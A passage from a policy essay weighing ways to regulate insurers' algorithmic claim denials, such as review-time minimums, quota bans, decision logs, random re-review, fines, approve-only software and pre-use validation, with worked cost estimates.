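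Insurers that use software would probably ask for a higher cap, and the laboratories' history gives them a precedent. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that in 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first device that helps people screen these slides and set its limit at 200 slides a day. A later device got a limit of 170. At 200 slides in eight hours, a reader has 2.4 minutes for each. The reasoning for the higher limits is that the software leaves a smaller area for the person to examine. An insurance reviewer who looks only at the pages a program has picked would also be faster, but would miss anything the program had missed.

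### What four minutes per denial would cost

If Cigna had spent four minutes on each of its 300,000 PxDx denials, the reviews would have taken 20,000 hours. Cigna would have needed about 63 full-time doctors, each working 160 hours a month, to finish them in two months. The table below assumes that an hour of a doctor's time costs $200, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Time per denial | Hours for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors over two months | Doctor's time per denial |
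|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 | $0.07 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 63 | $13 |
| 6 minutes | 30,000 | 94 | $20 |
| 12 minutes | 60,000 | 188 | $40 |

If the doctors spent four minutes on each denial, their time would cost $4 million over two months, or $24 million a year. Insurers can fairly say that review costs end up in premiums, but spread over the 18 million people in plans that Cigna covered or administered, this cost would be $1.33 per person per year.

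A four-minute minimum might also have changed little. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each nerve test it denied, so it could have paid $13 for four minutes of a doctor's time and kept most of the saving. The doctors mostly had billing codes to look at, and comparing two codes takes less than four minutes. A useful review would have required someone to request and organize the clinical notes, and Cigna would probably have paid most of these claims rather than bear that cost. A duty to obtain the notes would therefore have mattered more than a minimum review time.

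Paying 1.8 million extra claims a year, at $135 each, would also cost $243 million, or $13.50 per member. Some of that money would pay for tests that patients needed, and some would be wasted.

A doctor could still open a file, wait four minutes and sign, but the insurer would gain nothing from it. Hasty reviews save the insurer money because it can employ fewer doctors, and it would have to pay for the four minutes whether or not the doctor read anything. Most doctors with a patient's record in front of them and nothing else to do would presumably read some of it. The insurer would save money if a doctor could open ten files at once and run the timers simultaneously, which is another reason to prefer a daily cap to a timer on each file.

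The objection that a minimum review time would delay care is harder to answer. A minimum that applied only to denials wouldn't slow requests that software approves at once, or delay care when the insurer reviews a bill after treatment. But some patients in the doctor's queue should be approved, and they would wait longer if the doctor spent more time on the files ahead of theirs. The insurer could prevent this by hiring more doctors. Turnaround limits give it a reason to, especially in a state like Nebraska, where a late decision counts as an approval. An insurer that hired too few doctors would leave patients waiting until the last permitted day.

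### Quotas and pay

California banned speed quotas for pharmacists with SB 362, which took effect in January 2022. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7* defines a quota as a fixed number or formula that a pharmacy chain uses to measure how many times an individual pharmacist or technician performs a task that requires a licence. The chain may not set such a quota or tell its staff that one exists. It may still evaluate their competence and quality of care, but not by using quotas. The law applies to chains of 75 or more pharmacies, according to Hinshaw's *New California Law Prohibits Chain Community Pharmacy Productivity Quotas for Pharmacists*.

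A ban with the same wording would probably have covered Cigna's productivity score, a formula based on how many cases each doctor decided. It would certainly have covered the quota of 15 decisions an hour that Gail Miller's supervisor set at EviCore.

Quarles' *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California* reports that the California bill also addressed who is to blame for working conditions, citing pharmacists' "overwhelming workloads" and the state pharmacy board's difficulty in penalizing pharmacies whose working conditions "leave little choice but noncompliance". An insurer's medical director is in a similar position, because a medical board can discipline the doctor who signs without reading, but the insurer sets the doctor's targets.

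The pharmacists' union, UFCW, told members in *What Is a Quota Under SB 362 (Newman)?* (2023) that it had heard many employers were "trying to skirt the law" with benchmarks that might or might not be quotas. The union has an interest in reading the ban broadly, but the statute does leave room for workarounds. Quarles notes that it covers individuals, so a chain can arguably keep measuring whole stores. Under a similar ban, an insurer could require a team of ten doctors to decide 1,200 cases a day and leave them to put pressure on each other.

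An insurer might not even need a quota to rush its doctors. If 1,200 requests arrive every day, the law requires an answer within a week, and the insurer employs ten doctors, they will have about four minutes for each request. A quota ban makes it harder to punish someone like Debby Day for reading carefully, but it doesn't give her colleagues any more time. It also takes away an easy way for the insurer to notice a doctor who does very little work. The insurer could measure accuracy instead, as Day had asked Cigna to do.

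Medicaid and Nebraska already ban paying reviewers to deny care, and these bans cost almost nothing. But an insurer can easily comply and still encourage denials by rewarding speed, because agreeing with a prewritten denial is often the fastest way to finish a case. A ban on rewarding individual reviewers also may not affect the company that employs them. EviCore keeps part of the savings under some of its contracts, and the WISeR companies get a quarter of the savings they produce.

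CMS could remove that incentive from WISeR by paying the companies for the cost of their reviews, as it pays its regular contractors. But a company that earns the same whether it approves or denies a request has less reason to look hard for waste.

### Records of the review

A 2026 Florida bill, Florida House of Representatives' *HB 527*, would have required insurers to record the name and title of the person who made each decision to deny or reduce a claim, along with the date, time and basis of the decision. The House passed the bill 108–0 on 5 March, and it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026).

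That list doesn't include how long the review took, but the decision times alone would have been enough to expose a system like PxDx. If one doctor's name appears on 50 denials within ten seconds, it is clear that the doctor didn't read the files. Decision times are less useful for slower reviews, because a doctor could have spent a four-minute gap between two decisions reading the file or taking a break.

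A better log would record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. Insurers could record most of this at little expense, since their software already has to display the pages. The main drawback is that doctors would work under closer surveillance and might click through irrelevant pages to protect themselves. An insurer could encourage this, which would make its reviews look more thorough in the logs than they were.

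Logs are also useless if nobody outside the company sees them. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people affected by an algorithm need a right to evidence as well as an explanation. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in several fields. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and 11 cases is a very small sample. But lack of access to evidence was also a problem for the *Kisting-Leung* plaintiffs who couldn't show that PxDx had handled their claims.

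Stewart also proposes letting people test a decision by changing the inputs. In the earlier sleep study example, the doctor could resubmit the request with "heart failure" on page one instead of page four and see whether the program still recommended a denial. If the recommendation changed, the patient would have strong evidence that the program had overlooked something, without the insurer having to reveal how the program works. This could help a patient whose doctor has time to try it. But an office that resubmitted every denied request in ten versions could learn which words produce an approval, whether or not they were true.

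### Re-reading a random sample

Besides limiting how quickly slides are read, New York's laboratories must re-examine 10% of the gynecologic slides that a cytotechnologist has called negative. The second reader must be a pathologist, a supervisor or a cytotechnologist with three years' experience. A pathologist already confirms the suspicious slides, but without this check a mistaken negative would go unnoticed until the patient became ill. Most insurance denials also go unchecked, because few patients appeal and nobody looks at the other denials again.

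Outside doctors could re-read a random sample of an insurer's denials without knowing who had signed them or whether software had recommended them. If 13% of denials are wrong, as the inspector general found for 2019, a sample of only 400 would usually estimate that share to within about three percentage points. At half an hour per denial, the review would take 200 hours, a hundredth of the time that a four-minute minimum would have required for the PxDx denials.

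Such a sample would measure the problem but correct very little of it. The doctors would find about 52 wrong denials among the 400, but if the insurer had issued 300,000 denials, roughly 39,000 wrong ones would remain. The regulator would have to act on the result, such as by making the insurer reopen similar cases or pay a fine based on the estimated total. New York's laboratories, by contrast, re-examine enough slides to assess individual readers. Re-reading 10% of 300,000 denials at ten minutes each would take an insurer 5,000 hours.

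An insurer that ran its own re-reviews could choose lenient colleagues, show them the original decision or let them work as fast as the first reviewers. The regulator should therefore choose the sample of denials and the reviewers. The second review would also need to include a call to the treating doctor's office, because even a careful outside doctor would agree with a wrong denial if that office had never sent the crucial page.

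### Fines for overturned denials

A regulator could avoid most of that work by using the appeals that already happen. SB 363, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2025, would fine an insurer if the state's independent reviewers overturned more than half of its denials. The fine would be $50,000 for the first case above that threshold, between $100,000 and $400,000 for the second, and $1 million for each one after that, KFF Health News reported. A July version applied the test separately to medical and surgical care and to behavioral care, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 363 (Wiener)* (2025). The Assembly's health committee approved the bill 13–0.

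These amounts are much larger than the fines California has usually imposed. Suppose an insurer has 200 denials reviewed in one category and loses 110. It would pay between $8.15 million and $8.45 million for the ten cases above the threshold. If it lost exactly 100, it would pay nothing.

An insurer could avoid crossing that sharp threshold by reversing its weakest denials before they reach independent review. Those patients would get their care sooner, but the insurer would have improved only its handling of patients who pursue a case that far, and its first reviews could stay as careless as before. It would also benefit from anything that discouraged patients with strong cases from appealing, such as a confusing letter. A small insurer with only five reviews could cross the threshold through bad luck.

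The fine would work better if it depended on the errors found in a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. An insurer could then reduce the fine only by issuing fewer wrong denials or correcting them before the regulator drew the sample.

### Software that may only approve

Another option is to let software approve requests but not deny them. Software could still handle many requests under this rule, since Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. In Maryland General Assembly's *SB 791* (2024), legislators considered requiring insurers to run an online process that can approve electronic requests.

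Many insurers say they already work this way, but they usually mean that software doesn't issue the final denial. Mello and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the more complex ones without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. This would prevent the program from suggesting an answer before the reviewer has seen the evidence.

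It would also take away a tool that can help. UnitedHealthcare's page-finding software saved six to ten minutes per review in testing, and a doctor who has to search a 200-page record by hand may give up before finding the page that justifies an approval. If doing without such tools added six minutes to each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the extra work would total 410,000 hours, enough for about 214 full-time doctors. Insurers with 33 million members in these plans could afford that, though the real figure would be higher because doctors also read files they approve. Mello and colleagues accept that their rule would save less time.

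A compromise would let the reviewer search the record with software but hide any recommendation until the reviewer had entered a provisional decision. In Festor's experiment, the intensive care doctors who caught most of the dangerous advice had formed their own view before they saw the machine's advice. An insurer could undermine this by letting its doctors enter "deny" on every file and then confirm it.

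Even if software never recommends a denial, a medical director who knows that it approves nine requests in ten will expect the tenth to be weak. The insurer can also make the program approve fewer requests, as former employees said EviCore did with its "dial". A regulator could address the doctors' expectations by having the insurer send them some clearly approvable requests at random. Doctors who denied many of these would probably not be reading them. Patients would wait longer for an answer, so the insurer should use old requests where it can.

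### Approval before use

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, wants regulators to test coverage algorithms before insurers can use them. Oliva first looked to the FDA, arguing that its power over medical devices already covers these programs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025). Oliva's 2026 article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, turns to the states instead.

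*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), an admiring review, describes a plan for states to pass a model law called the Algorithm Validation Act and set up Algorithm Policy Offices staffed by data scientists, biostatisticians and other specialists. A vendor would have to validate its algorithm before anyone could use it for coverage decisions, and the office would keep monitoring it. Patients would get enough information to support an appeal and could sue over violations.

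Oliva hopes to avoid conflict with ERISA by placing the duties on the company that supplies the software, not on the health plan. ERISA generally doesn't override state laws that apply to everyone, such as product safety rules. A state can regulate the safety of a lift in an office building even if the office belongs to a benefit plan, and Oliva argues that it can regulate the plan's software in the same way.

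Oliva admits that courts might disagree. They could reason that many businesses use lifts, while a coverage algorithm's only purpose is to help decide claims, which is central to what a benefit plan does. If they do, Oliva argues, the law would still reach Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans, government and church plans, and employers' insured plans. Monahan calls this a meaningful improvement, with a gap "only for self-insured employer plans". But those plans cover 71% of workers with employer coverage. It is also doubtful that the law would reach Medicare Advantage, because Judge Tunheim held that federal law displaced the state insurance and consumer claims against UnitedHealth.

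If the law survived, it could catch some errors that a clinician's review misses. To validate a list like PxDx, an office could take 1,000 claims that failed the list, have doctors read the patients' notes, and count how many of the services were medically necessary. Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test would have counted as an error. The office would need this new review because a model that had learned to copy an insurer's wrong denials would score perfectly when tested against the insurer's past decisions.

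Validation would leave a loophole if a vendor passed the test with one approval threshold and the insurer later chose another. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* explains that since December 2024, FDA guidance has let manufacturers use their first application to describe future changes to their software and how they will test them. This partly solves the problem of changing software, and a state could require the same for thresholds. State approval could also make rubber-stamping worse by leading doctors to trust a program more, which is harder to prevent.

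The process would be slow and expensive. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, and even if only 50 affect coverage, an office would have to test each one and check its updates. ArentFox Schiff warns that the cost of lifelong regulation can keep small companies out of the market for health AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the FDA to relax its rules for medical software in exchange for more transparency. Oliva responds to the complaint about innovation by arguing that it is "a regulatory success" if validation makes it unprofitable to sell a clinically unsound algorithm.

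### Is human review the wrong safeguard?

Some scholars think that legislators put too much faith in the human reviewer. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green doubts that people can do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let institutions blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. When a denial turns out to be wrong, an insurer can blame the medical director who signed it.

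Green also criticizes sole-basis rules, because an institution can escape them by adding a superficial human step. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes a related complaint that American policymakers increasingly treat keeping a human in the loop as the default answer. Workload is part of the difficulty. In remarks to the Financial Times about Google's email service, Green said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

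On this view, it makes more sense to test the software and audit its results. An auditor can run 10,000 old requests through a program overnight, changing one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a doctor. Correcting the program also helps every later patient, while a doctor who catches an error usually helps only one. A state with a fixed budget for protecting patients may prevent more wrong denials by paying for tests than by making insurers hire 63 doctors to look at billing codes.

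That argument is strong against relying on signatures but weaker for removing the doctor. Testers can find only the kinds of error they think to look for, and may miss those that affect patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. An audit may also come months after a patient has left a nursing facility too early. A reviewer who reads the file on the day of the decision can still prevent the harm, and can call the treating doctor if a page is missing. Audits also help only if somebody carries them out. Mello and colleagues point out that Medicare Advantage rules set standards for AI but don't require plans to have a process for ensuring compliance.

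Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. Green wrote about governments, so the procedure fits WISeR better than it fits a private insurer. CMS would have had to show in advance that the companies' clinicians could catch the software's mistakes. That would have been hard to show for Innovaccer, whose software was still incomplete a month before the launch.

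A state could ask insurers for the same evidence without copying the whole procedure. Suppose the state took 200 old files for which independent doctors had already determined the right decision, attached a wrong recommendation to 20 of them, and mixed all 200 into the medical directors' ordinary queue. Catching 18 of the 20 would be good evidence that review at that insurer works, whatever its speed, but if the directors caught only four, the insurer couldn't rely on their signatures. At ten minutes a file, the test would take the directors about 33 hours. The insurer would have to keep its usual targets in place and not warn anyone, because doctors who knew about the test would read more carefully.
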